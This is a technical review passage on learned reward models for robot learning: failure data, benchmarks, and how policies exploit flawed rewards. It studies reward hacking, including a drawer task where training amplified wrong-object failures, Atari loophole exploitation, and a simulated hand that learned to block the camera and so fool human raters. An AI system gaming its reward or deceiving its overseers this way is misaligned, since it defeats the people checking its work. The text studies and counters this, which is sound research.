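Since real failures are scarce, developers make artificial ones from successes. ReWiND plays part of a demonstration backwards. If a 100-frame video stops at frame 60, with the gripper closed on the handle, and then runs back 20 frames, the progress label rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. The result looks like a robot that grasped the handle, let go and backed away. Real accidents look different, however. A dropped cup falls and rolls, while a cup in a rewound video sinks to the table with the gripper.

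Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, add comparisons between videos. A failed attempt has no obvious progress label, since the robot may have almost finished before it dropped the object, but it is clearly worse than a success. Their model is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. It has one output for progress, one for success and one for which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. The pairs for comparison come from three sources:

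- a success and a failure, or two attempts with different progress scores, under the same instruction;
- two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them;
- a demonstration and a partly rewound copy of it.

Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the network cannot use length as a sign of quality. Robometer's scores had a 14 per cent higher rank correlation on average than those of earlier models, and Robometer was 32 per cent better at distinguishing successful from flawed attempts. However, the robot's reward is the progress score, and the preference is a separate output. When a failure has no progress label, the comparison affects the progress score only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share.

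In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) grade only the end of an episode, from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They create failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the task is finished. Their real failures come from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and score the results.

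They trained the 4-billion-parameter version on different data mixtures to see what each kind of failure contributed. The table gives the average error in grades (lower is better).

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena part only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any invented failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a general model needs the invented failures. But outside RoboArena, the benchmark's failures come from the same relabelling and cutting, with people checking the grades. RoboArena, in the last column, contains the robots' own failures, and there the invented ones made no difference. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on invented failures learns to recognise them in many settings, but it doesn't show whether this training helps with real failures outside RoboArena.

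The finished model was still useful for training a real WidowX arm, which Lee and colleagues did with the 8-billion-parameter version on two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person supplied the reward. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5 to 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with a person. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a commercial model built for robotics, supplied the reward, success reached 45 per cent on the drawer task and 10 per cent on the toy task.

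### Agreement with human rankings

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models against human judgement: ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress. They used RoboArena recordings in which different policies attempted the same task from similar starting positions and a person scored each attempt from 0 to 100. For each pair of attempts with different human scores, they added up each model's rewards over each video and checked whether the attempt with the higher human score also had the higher total reward.

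The models agreed with the human ranking on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking and placing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52 to 62 per cent for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate during pouring, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In both cases the arm completed most of the expected motion, which time labels reward.

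The decline across tasks may partly reflect harder comparisons. A pair counts even if its human scores differ by a single point, so agreement would fall if tool use produces more near-ties. Adding up rewards can also favour longer videos. Neither effect explains why the rewards kept rising during a spill.

### Judging finished runs and noticing setbacks

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark designed to separate progress on a task from the cues that usually accompany it. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies working on 52 real-robot tasks. The labels record which task conditions hold at each moment, so the robot loses credit when it undoes something it had achieved. Four sets of videos each isolate one problem: motion without the required effect, a wrong object or destination, an achievement that is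 later lost, and a camera view that hides the decisive moment. The study tested 27 evaluators, including 19 specialised reward models. Most of the others were general vision-language models.

The best evaluators were good at judging finished runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder each gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time. Random choice would do so less than half the time. For Robometer, RoboReward and GPT-6.1 Sol, the top-scoring tenth of runs contained about twice the overall share of full successes.

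The evaluators did much worse at tracking progress during a run. The benchmark compares frames one second apart and checks whether the score moves in the same direction as the task. In the table, the first column is the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful runs. The second is the rank agreement between final scores and actual completion, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The third is the share of real setbacks where the score fell, and the fourth is the share of score drops that matched a real setback.

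| Evaluator | Follows elapsed time | Ranks finished runs | Setbacks noticed | Falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer (4B) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.27 | 42% | 17% |
| Flora-Rewarder (27B) | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Elapsed time alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | none |

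The last row is a control that ignores the video and counts seconds. It gets a perfect score in the first column, a measure developers often use to show that a reward model tracks progress. GVL and Flora-Rewarder detect the most setbacks in this table, but about five out of six of the drops in their scores are false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol is usually right when its score drops, but it misses three quarters of the setbacks. RoboReward's result partly reflects its design, since it grades completed episodes on a five-grade scale that is too coarse to register most one-second changes.

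Wrong destinations were particularly difficult. General vision-language models detected a dropped object far more often than a careful placement in the wrong spot, and every specialised model missed at least half of the wrong placements. A drop looks like a setback, but a wrong placement involves the same grasp, transport and release as a right one, so a model can detect it only by comparing the destination with the instruction. Training with relabelled instructions teaches a model to distinguish videos of different tasks, but it is less help in recognising that a robot performing the right task has chosen the wrong drawer.

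None of the evaluators could indicate that the camera view showed too little to judge. When a view contained no evidence about the task, most of the evaluators that compared two frames at a time still indicated progress. Extra cameras helped the evaluators that had a separate input for each camera.

These results suggest that the same model may suit some uses better than others. To choose the best of ten finished runs or filter a dataset, it only has to rank the runs correctly by final score. To reward every step, it has to lower the score when the gripper loses the handle, which no evaluator did reliably.

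### Four ways to collect failures

If the errors come from a lack of failures in the training data, adding some should help. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared four sources of failure data on five tasks with a Franka arm. The most demanding to collect was kinaesthetic teaching, in which a person guides the arm through a deliberate failure and the robot then repeats it on camera. The others were rollouts of the pretrained policy π₀, videos of a person failing at the task by hand, and scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene. They fine-tuned Robometer on each source separately, using the same successful demonstrations each time.

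They then used each version of Robometer to train π₀ on three tasks, with 20 test trials per task. Success averaged 40 per cent with the unadapted reward and between 60 and 73 per cent with the adapted rewards, of which kinaesthetic teaching did best. Each average comes from only 60 trials, so the differences among the four sources could be due to chance.

Cup stacking accounts for much of the gain. π₀ stacked the cups in 45 per cent of trials before any reinforcement learning, but in only 5 per cent after training on the unadapted reward. On a recorded attempt, that reward gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some of the cups were already stacked. If training had left the policy at 45 per cent, the average for the unadapted reward would have been 53 per cent instead of 40. Much of the benefit of failure data therefore came from preventing a bad reward from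 ruining a usable policy. The damage occurred even though the reward also included a person's correct success label at the end of each episode.

More data did not always help. On recorded test episodes, ten π₀ rollouts per task improved Robometer about as much as five kinaesthetic recordings, but twenty made it worse than no adaptation. Up to ten simulated failures per task helped, but 25 to 30 hurt performance. Larger datasets meant longer training, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues could not tell whether the extra data or the extra training caused the decline.

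### Whether the failures have to be real

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that robotics laboratories should collect and release real failures, including dangerous ones, instead of discarding them. In their experiments, adding written descriptions of typical failures to GVL's prompt had almost no effect. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10 per cent, but only when the prompt also included a reward for every step of the failed video.

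The step-by-step rewards came from GVL. Tian and colleagues sampled ten sets of rewards for a pair of attempts and kept one that agreed with the human preference. The prompt therefore contained human judgement as well as a failure, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The examples also came from the tasks under test, so the gain may not extend to tasks with no recorded failures. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that GVL, running on GPT-4o, barely changed with any of their four sources. Their prompts gave one score per failed attempt, which fits the finding that a failure is most informative when the labels show where it went wrong.

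The robot results of Thiruvenkadam and colleagues weaken the case for collecting failures on a physical robot. Videos of human hands and simulated failures worked nearly as well as kinaesthetic teaching, although neither shows a real robot failing. But these were deliberate failures at the same tasks in the same scene, so they resembled the robot's likely mistakes much more closely than rewound or relabelled videos do. The evidence supports using relevant failures over generic ones, but is less clear on whether a physical robot has to produce them.

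Another objection is that a reward model should recognise when it is unsure, and so would not need broad coverage of failures. Tian and colleagues reply that how often a model accepts a failure cannot be measured from successes alone, because the rate depends on failures the model has never been tested on. Two recent methods still try to use only successes.

### Comparing the motion with a successful one

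Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, reject progress as the thing to measure. Progress orders the states along a successful demonstration, but spilled liquid or an object on the floor corresponds to no point on that path. Their model instead predicts how the scene should change over the next short interval if the robot is succeeding, given the instruction and the recent images. It then compares the actual change with the prediction. Both are arrows in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder. Let a be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one, and let m be the shorter length divided by the longer. The reward is

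r = am − 0.3(1 − m), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

| Actual change, compared with the prediction | a | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction and size | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same direction, half or twice the size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| At right angles, same size | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Almost no change | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Opposite direction, same size | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

An arm that hovers beside the handle loses 0.30 per step, however far along the task it looks, and one that pushes the drawer shut loses more. A progress score would give the hovering arm the same high value at every step. In tests by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, the method separated successes from failures more clearly than progress-based rewards did, reduced reward hacking, and led to better policies, including on four real tabletop tasks.

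The method still depends on how well the predictor generalises. After the gripper has missed the handle, the predictor has to predict a successful next movement from a situation that the demonstrations may not include. The right response may be to back away and try again. If the predictor has learned only forward approaches, it will probably penalise backing away.

### Withholding reward when the match is uncertain

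*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still measures progress but gives no reward when the estimate is doubtful. Its model learns from ordinary videos to judge whether two five-frame clips show the same stage of the same motion. For a new task, it needs one successful demonstration, which it divides into clips with progress values from 0 to 1. As the robot trains, the model compares the robot's latest clip with every demonstration clip and takes the progress value of the best match. The reward is 1 if the match is strong enough and the progress value is higher than any reached so far in the episode, and 0 otherwise.

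On one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, RARM gave the failure 0.50 times as much reward as the success. When Yang and colleagues used the same rule to turn other models' progress scores into rewards, the ratio was 0.88 for Robometer and 0.97 for GVL. Without the confidence threshold, RARM gave the failure about 1.89 times as much reward as the success.

They also trained π₀ on a real two-armed robot. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded before training and after 90 practice episodes with each reward.

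| Task | Before training | Success label only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Taking an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer's reward was much worse than a plain success label on the handover, so a detailed reward can be less useful than a sparse one if the details are wrong. RARM did best throughout, but the comparison is uneven because RARM had a demonstration of each task, while Robometer relied on its general training.

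The threshold comes from comparing the demonstration with itself, which shows how strong a genuine match should be. This limits how often the model rejects real progress but not how often it accepts a failure, which is the gap that Tian and colleagues identified. RARM's score also never falls within an episode. If the robot opens the drawer halfway and then knocks it shut, it keeps its reward, though it can't earn the same reward twice. Yang and colleagues add that the images may not show small differences in contact or grip, and that repetitive tasks confuse the matching because the same view occurs at several stages.

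Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, also start from successes, but they create negative examples by cutting 3 to 10 demonstrations short, before the task is complete. A second vision-language model then rewrites the instruction until the first, which judges success, stops accepting the unfinished versions. This corrects premature approval, such as declaring success when the robot has only picked up the object. The shortened demonstrations include no cases with the wrong object, so they cannot test whether the model would accept one.

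### Why offline scores predict training results only loosely

Training a robot takes hours, so developers want to choose a reward model by testing it on recorded videos. Lee and colleagues found that this works in simulation. They trained policies on three tasks with reward models of varying quality, and the correlation between a model's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.83. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot with 15 combinations of reward and task. The policy's success had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the model ranked attempts and 0.24 with how well it detected success, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

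The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues compared an untrained model with successive versions of a trained one, so the models varied widely in quality. They tested these models on recordings from the same simulated tasks. On the real robot, most of the rewards were already reasonable, and the test videos came from policies other than the one being trained. With only 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. The offline test did identify the unadapted reward on cup stacking as broken, since it scored badly on both measures, but the test could not rank the good rewards.

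Even a large and precise test of average error would not fully show how useful a reward model is for training. Suppose a model grades 99 of 100 test videos perfectly and gives a 5 to one failure that deserves a 1. Its average error is 0.04, far better than the 0.665 of the best model on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, but a policy that can reproduce that failure can earn full marks without doing the task. A second model that scores every video exactly one point too low has an average error of 1. It still ranks every attempt correctly, and a policy trained on its end-of-episode scores would learn the right behaviour.

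Testing on a fixed set of videos also weights each mistake by how often it occurs in them, but training changes what the robot does. It makes behaviour that the reward overrates more common, even if that behaviour was too rare to affect the test. Success can rise at the same time. In CriticHack, optimising a policy against a frozen reward increased both completed tasks and wrong-object failures.

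## What happens when a policy optimises against a flawed reward

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects without a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the policy. People saw the scene from only one camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object. According to OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that human feedback does not rule out such tricks, since the policy can learn to change what the person sees.

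Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when optimisation makes a behaviour more frequent because its reward is too high. An overly high reward does no harm if the policy never produces the behaviour.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward, and J̃(π) its expected return under the proxy, the reward that training uses. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

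J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The rewards are unhackable if the set contains no such pair.

In their example, a robot earns a true reward of 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

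That example assumes that each policy always cleans the same rooms. The condition becomes much stricter if policies can act at random. Suppose the true reward is 1 for opening the middle drawer and the proxy is 1 for opening any drawer. If every policy always does the same thing, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. But suppose policy A opens the middle drawer 98 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing, while policy B opens the top drawer 99 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. The proxy return is 0.98 for A and 0.99 for B, but the true return is 0.98 for A and 0 for B.

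Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general case. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and action, and changing a random policy's action probabilities can shift these frequencies by small amounts in many directions. If the two rewards weight the frequencies differently, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, since A and B both come within 0.02 of the best possible proxy return.

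A learned reward will almost never rank all policies perfectly, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also caution that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, because training may never move between two policies that the learned and true rewards rank in opposite order. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their definition too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

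### Low average error, high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on test data. After training, the important measure is regret, the difference in true return between the best possible policy and the one that training produced. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and others that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

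A simple bound shows when low error is enough. Let ε be the average error over the data, and let m be the smallest share of the data that any possible behaviour has. An error of size e on one behaviour adds at least m × e to the average, so the errors on any two behaviours add up to at most ε/m. Suppose the policy adopts the behaviour with the highest learned reward instead of the truly best one. It can do so only if the errors on those two behaviours make up for the true difference, so

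regret ≤ ε/m.

With 20 possible behaviours, each making up 5 per cent of the data, an average error of 0.01 limits the regret to 0.2. If one behaviour makes up only 0.01 per cent of the data, the limit is 100, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Low average error therefore guarantees low regret only if the data contain enough examples of every behaviour the policy might learn, including failures.

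### How optimisation reweights rollouts

Another protection is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀(τ) be the probability of rollout τ under the initial policy and π(τ) its probability after training. The objective is

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to π(τ) must be the same for every rollout:

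r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β = constant.

Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This exponential tilt has the same form as the maximum-entropy model, except that it starts from the initial policy's probabilities instead of equal ones. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. The formula assumes that training can change the probability of each rollout independently, which a real policy can do only approximately.

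Luo and colleagues' main experiment shows the effect of the tilt when the reward is flawed. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The initial policy succeeds in 17.2 per cent of rollouts. In another 14.1 per cent it pulls the upper drawer further open instead, a wrong-object failure. Robometer, the reward model trained on progress labels and comparisons between videos, gives the successes a mean score of 0.64 and the wrong-object failures 0.61. The remaining 68.7 per cent of rollouts average about 0.18.

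Let β be 0.5, and suppose that every rollout scores the mean of its class. The new weights are

- successes: 0.172 × exp(0.64/0.5) = 0.62
- wrong-object failures: 0.141 × exp(0.61/0.5) = 0.48
- other failures: 0.687 × exp(0.18/0.5) = 0.98

Dividing each by their total, 2.08, gives 30 per cent successes, 23 per cent wrong-object failures and 47 per cent other failures. Although Robometer scores successes higher than wrong-object failures, both become more common because they replace the low-scoring failures. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean score is above the mean of all rollouts, which is 0.32 here.

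Stronger optimisation can make a policy better or worse. Luo and colleagues also used a second starting policy, on a different drawer layout. Its wrong-object failures score higher than its successes (0.70 against 0.63). The table shows the same calculation for both policies, as a percentage of rollouts.

| Strength of penalty | First policy, successes | First policy, wrong object | Second policy, successes | Second policy, wrong object |
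|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 | 14 | 23 | 17 |
| β = 0.5 | 30 | 23 | 36 | 30 |
| β = 0.1 | 61 | 37 | 40 | 59 |
| β = 0.01 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 100 |

Luo and colleagues distinguish two regimes. At first, most rollouts are low-scoring failures, and successes and wrong-object failures both increase. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring rollouts become the most common. If those are wrong-object failures, the success rate falls while the learned reward keeps rising. The calculation probably overestimates how well the first policy does, because real scores vary within each class, and the policy could still come to favour a few very high-scoring wrong-object failures even if wrong-object failures score lower than successes on average.

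Because Robometer's scores lie between 0 and 1, the tilt can multiply a rollout's probability by at most exp(1/β), or 7.4 at β = 0.5. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts would stay rare. Unbounded rewards, such as AIRL's f, have no such limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while doing no better than the initial policy. Suppose one rollout in a trillion receives a mistaken reward of one million. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds 1,000 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 and no change to the other 99.9 per cent of rollouts. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had errors consistent with light tails, and the KL penalty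 works for errors of that kind.

### The drawer experiment

Luo and colleagues trained the drawer policy, a diffusion policy, with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 practice episodes, keeping the learned reward frozen throughout. They measured outcomes on 512 fixed test episodes, using the simulator's record of each drawer's position. Control runs used the same starting policy, training method and budget, but based the reward on how far the middle drawer actually opened. The table shows the change from the starting policy in percentage points.

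| Starting policy and reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| First, RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| First, Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| First, true completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Second, Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Second, true completion | 3 | +13.3 | −1.6 |

All five Robometer runs from the first policy increased both outcomes. Under the true signal, the changes in wrong-object failures are small enough to be noise. Only the reward differed, so it caused the increase in wrong-object failures. The same increase appeared with RoboReward, which learns to grade finished episodes from 1 to 5. Robometer's own training recipe, which rewards progress and ends an episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, did no better. In a related set of drawer rollouts,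 89 per cent of wrong-object failures passed that success test, compared with only 73 per cent of successes.

The Robometer policy is worse than the one it started from if the harm from a wrong-object failure, such as pulling out the wrong drawer, exceeds about 94 per cent of the value of a success, because the extra failures then outweigh the extra successes. Skalse and colleagues describe hacking as poor performance on the true reward. A true reward that counted only task completion would not reflect the damage here, because completion improved.

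The tilt predicted the direction of these changes but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues chose β to match the rise in Robometer's score over eight training runs. With that β, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting can only change how often the old rollouts occur, while real training also creates new behaviour.

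Stopping training early would not have helped much. With the second starting policy, success had risen by 3.1 points and wrong-object failures by 2.0 points halfway through training. By the end, they had risen by 8.4 and 3.8 points, so stopping early would have prevented some failures but also lost some of the gain in success.

The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy and three policies from each kind of training, without further training, on a Franka arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 per cent with the starting policy to 24.2 per cent after Robometer training, but were 10.0 per cent after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent after Robometer training and 20.0 per cent after training on true completion. The 14.2-point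 gap in wrong-object failures between the two kinds of training has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

### Why the usual checks passed

A developer would probably have trusted this reward, because the success rate rose during training and Robometer had seemed accurate beforehand. Its AUROC on the first policy's rollouts was 0.85. AUROC, the usual measure of such accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

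That figure is an average over two very different kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 352 were ordinary ones, such as missing the handle, and successes outscored them with an AUROC of 0.914. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, for which the AUROC was 0.539. The overall figure is

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.85.

If every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. A test set full of obvious failures can therefore hide the fact that a reward model never recognises the failure that training will amplify.

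Luo and colleagues traced the error to how Robometer handles the instruction. When they rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores dropped to about 0.01, so the model distinguishes between kinds of task. When they changed the instruction to ask for the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle one still scored higher, 0.75 against 0.60. RoboReward had the same error. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" did not fix the reward, because the difference was higher for most wrong-object failures than for successes.

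### Predicting an exploit before training

The tilt needs only the initial policy's rollouts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions. They chose a second simulated task, in which the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave another cube alone. The initial policy chose a cube largely by its position, so training could easily turn a correct stack into a wrong one. Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether or not it was the red one.

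Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase only if the wrong cube was in the second position. When it was there and nearly the same red as the right cube, wrong stacks scored 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Training on Robometer in this arrangement raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 per cent, while training on true success eliminated them. Training on Robometer also eliminated them when the two cubes were swapped, and in a third arrangement where the target came first and the wrong cube was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Success rose to more than 80 per cent in these last two arrangements.

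The swapped arrangement shows that the prediction depends on judging which options the policy is choosing between. Wrong stacks scored 0.52 there, well above the mean of 0.34 for all rollouts, so comparing them with all rollouts, as in the drawer task, would have given the wrong prediction, an increase. The policy was choosing between the two positions, so the right comparison was with correct stacks, which scored 0.73.

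Luo and colleagues reached the second regime with a more restricted form of training. They left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a selector that picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences for it. In one drawer run with Robometer as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54, while Robometer's mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. Training the selector on the true signal produced 54 successes, so the policy could do the task and the failures came from the reward.

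Across both tasks, two reward models and two training methods, exploitation clearly increased wrong-object failures in 11 of 29 settings. The tilt's predicted changes correlated strongly with the measured ones (0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success), but these predictions used the reward gain that each run had already reached. A simpler quantity, the mean score of wrong-object failures minus the overall mean, needs no information from training. In the drawer settings with Robometer, it correlated at 0.80 with the measured change, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

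### A check and a repair

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test episodes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they would replace.

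The check takes 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine studies that trained the full policy, and seven of those predictions were made before training. On the physical robot's videos, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all rollouts, so the check would have rejected the reward there too.

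The fix changes the reward model's input images. After each simulated rollout, it moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, renders the frames again and scores them with the same frozen Robometer. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer and the robot opened only the upper one, the new images show the upper drawer back in its starting position and the middle drawer still shut. The mean score of wrong-object failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while that of successes falls only from 0.64 to 0.61.

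Training on the re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points. Training on true completion gave about the same results. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had made results worse, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical robot, the repaired policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent of 120 trials. Rendering the final scene again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving objects back. Withholding reward whenever an unnamed object moved was far too strict, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer.

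The evidence for both methods comes from two simulated tasks, only one of which Luo and colleagues also tried on a physical robot. The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. The check doesn't need one if a person labels the videos, but someone has to name the type of failure in advance, and the initial policy has to produce examples of it. A robot that learns to block the camera only late in training would pass the check. The repair would not catch this failure either, because it corrects only for the movement of unnamed objects. The repair also hides side effects, so a robot that opens both drawers gets the same reward as one that opens only the middle drawer. Tasks that require moving something out of the way would need a different rule.

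### Frozen rewards and updated ones

One alternative is to keep correcting the reward as the policy changes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their reward model learned from comparisons between short clips, and they kept adding comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour during training. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the game's true score. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

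Agents trained with a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being updated, although a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents with the frozen model did much worse, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score fell. Persistent reward hacking occurred only with the frozen model. When the reward model was updated during training, performance sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, until new comparisons corrected the error.

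This is good evidence for updating, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of freezing a reward from the effect of reusing it. The frozen model was used to train a new agent, while the updated one had developed alongside its own agent. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), which uses the same kind of test, found that earlier work had offered little explanation for such failures beyond training for too long and a lack of data on unfamiliar behaviour.

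Updating a reward model also depends on correct new labels. The simulated hand's reward model received new human comparisons throughout training, but the hand still learned to block the view, because this deceived the people giving the comparisons. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes experiments with a training signal that adds a bonus for hacking. A reward model that kept learning from that signal would learn the bonus, so the experimenters froze the model for one of the experimental comparisons. This was sufficient when the early training data captured the true reward. In a test environment called Absent Supervisor, where the early data did not capture it, policies hacked the frozen reward.

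A smaller experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that correct labels can help considerably. They trained a simple classifier on 384 drawer rollouts with outcome labels from the simulator. Some rollouts came from policies already trained against a learned reward, so the training data included the results of earlier optimisation. They then froze the classifier and used it as the reward for the second starting policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's output worked no better than using the classifier alone. However, the classifier was trained for only this task, and a general reward model is meant to avoid collecting labels for each new task.

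Adversarial IRL updates the reward without new labels, because it treats all of the policy's rollouts as negative examples. In principle this should suppress the wrong-drawer exploit, in which the robot pulls the upper drawer instead of the middle one. The more often the policy did this, the more negative examples of it the discriminator would get. Since the demonstrations never show this behaviour, an ideal discriminator would give it the lowest possible reward.

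The correction may not last, though. Once the policy stops opening the upper drawer, recent rollouts contain no examples of that behaviour, and the training objective no longer determines its score. If the score drifts up, the policy can return to the old behaviour. Keeping old rollouts among the negative examples makes this less likely. But the reward still changes while the policy is learning from it, which causes instability, and the robot's successes still count as negative examples.

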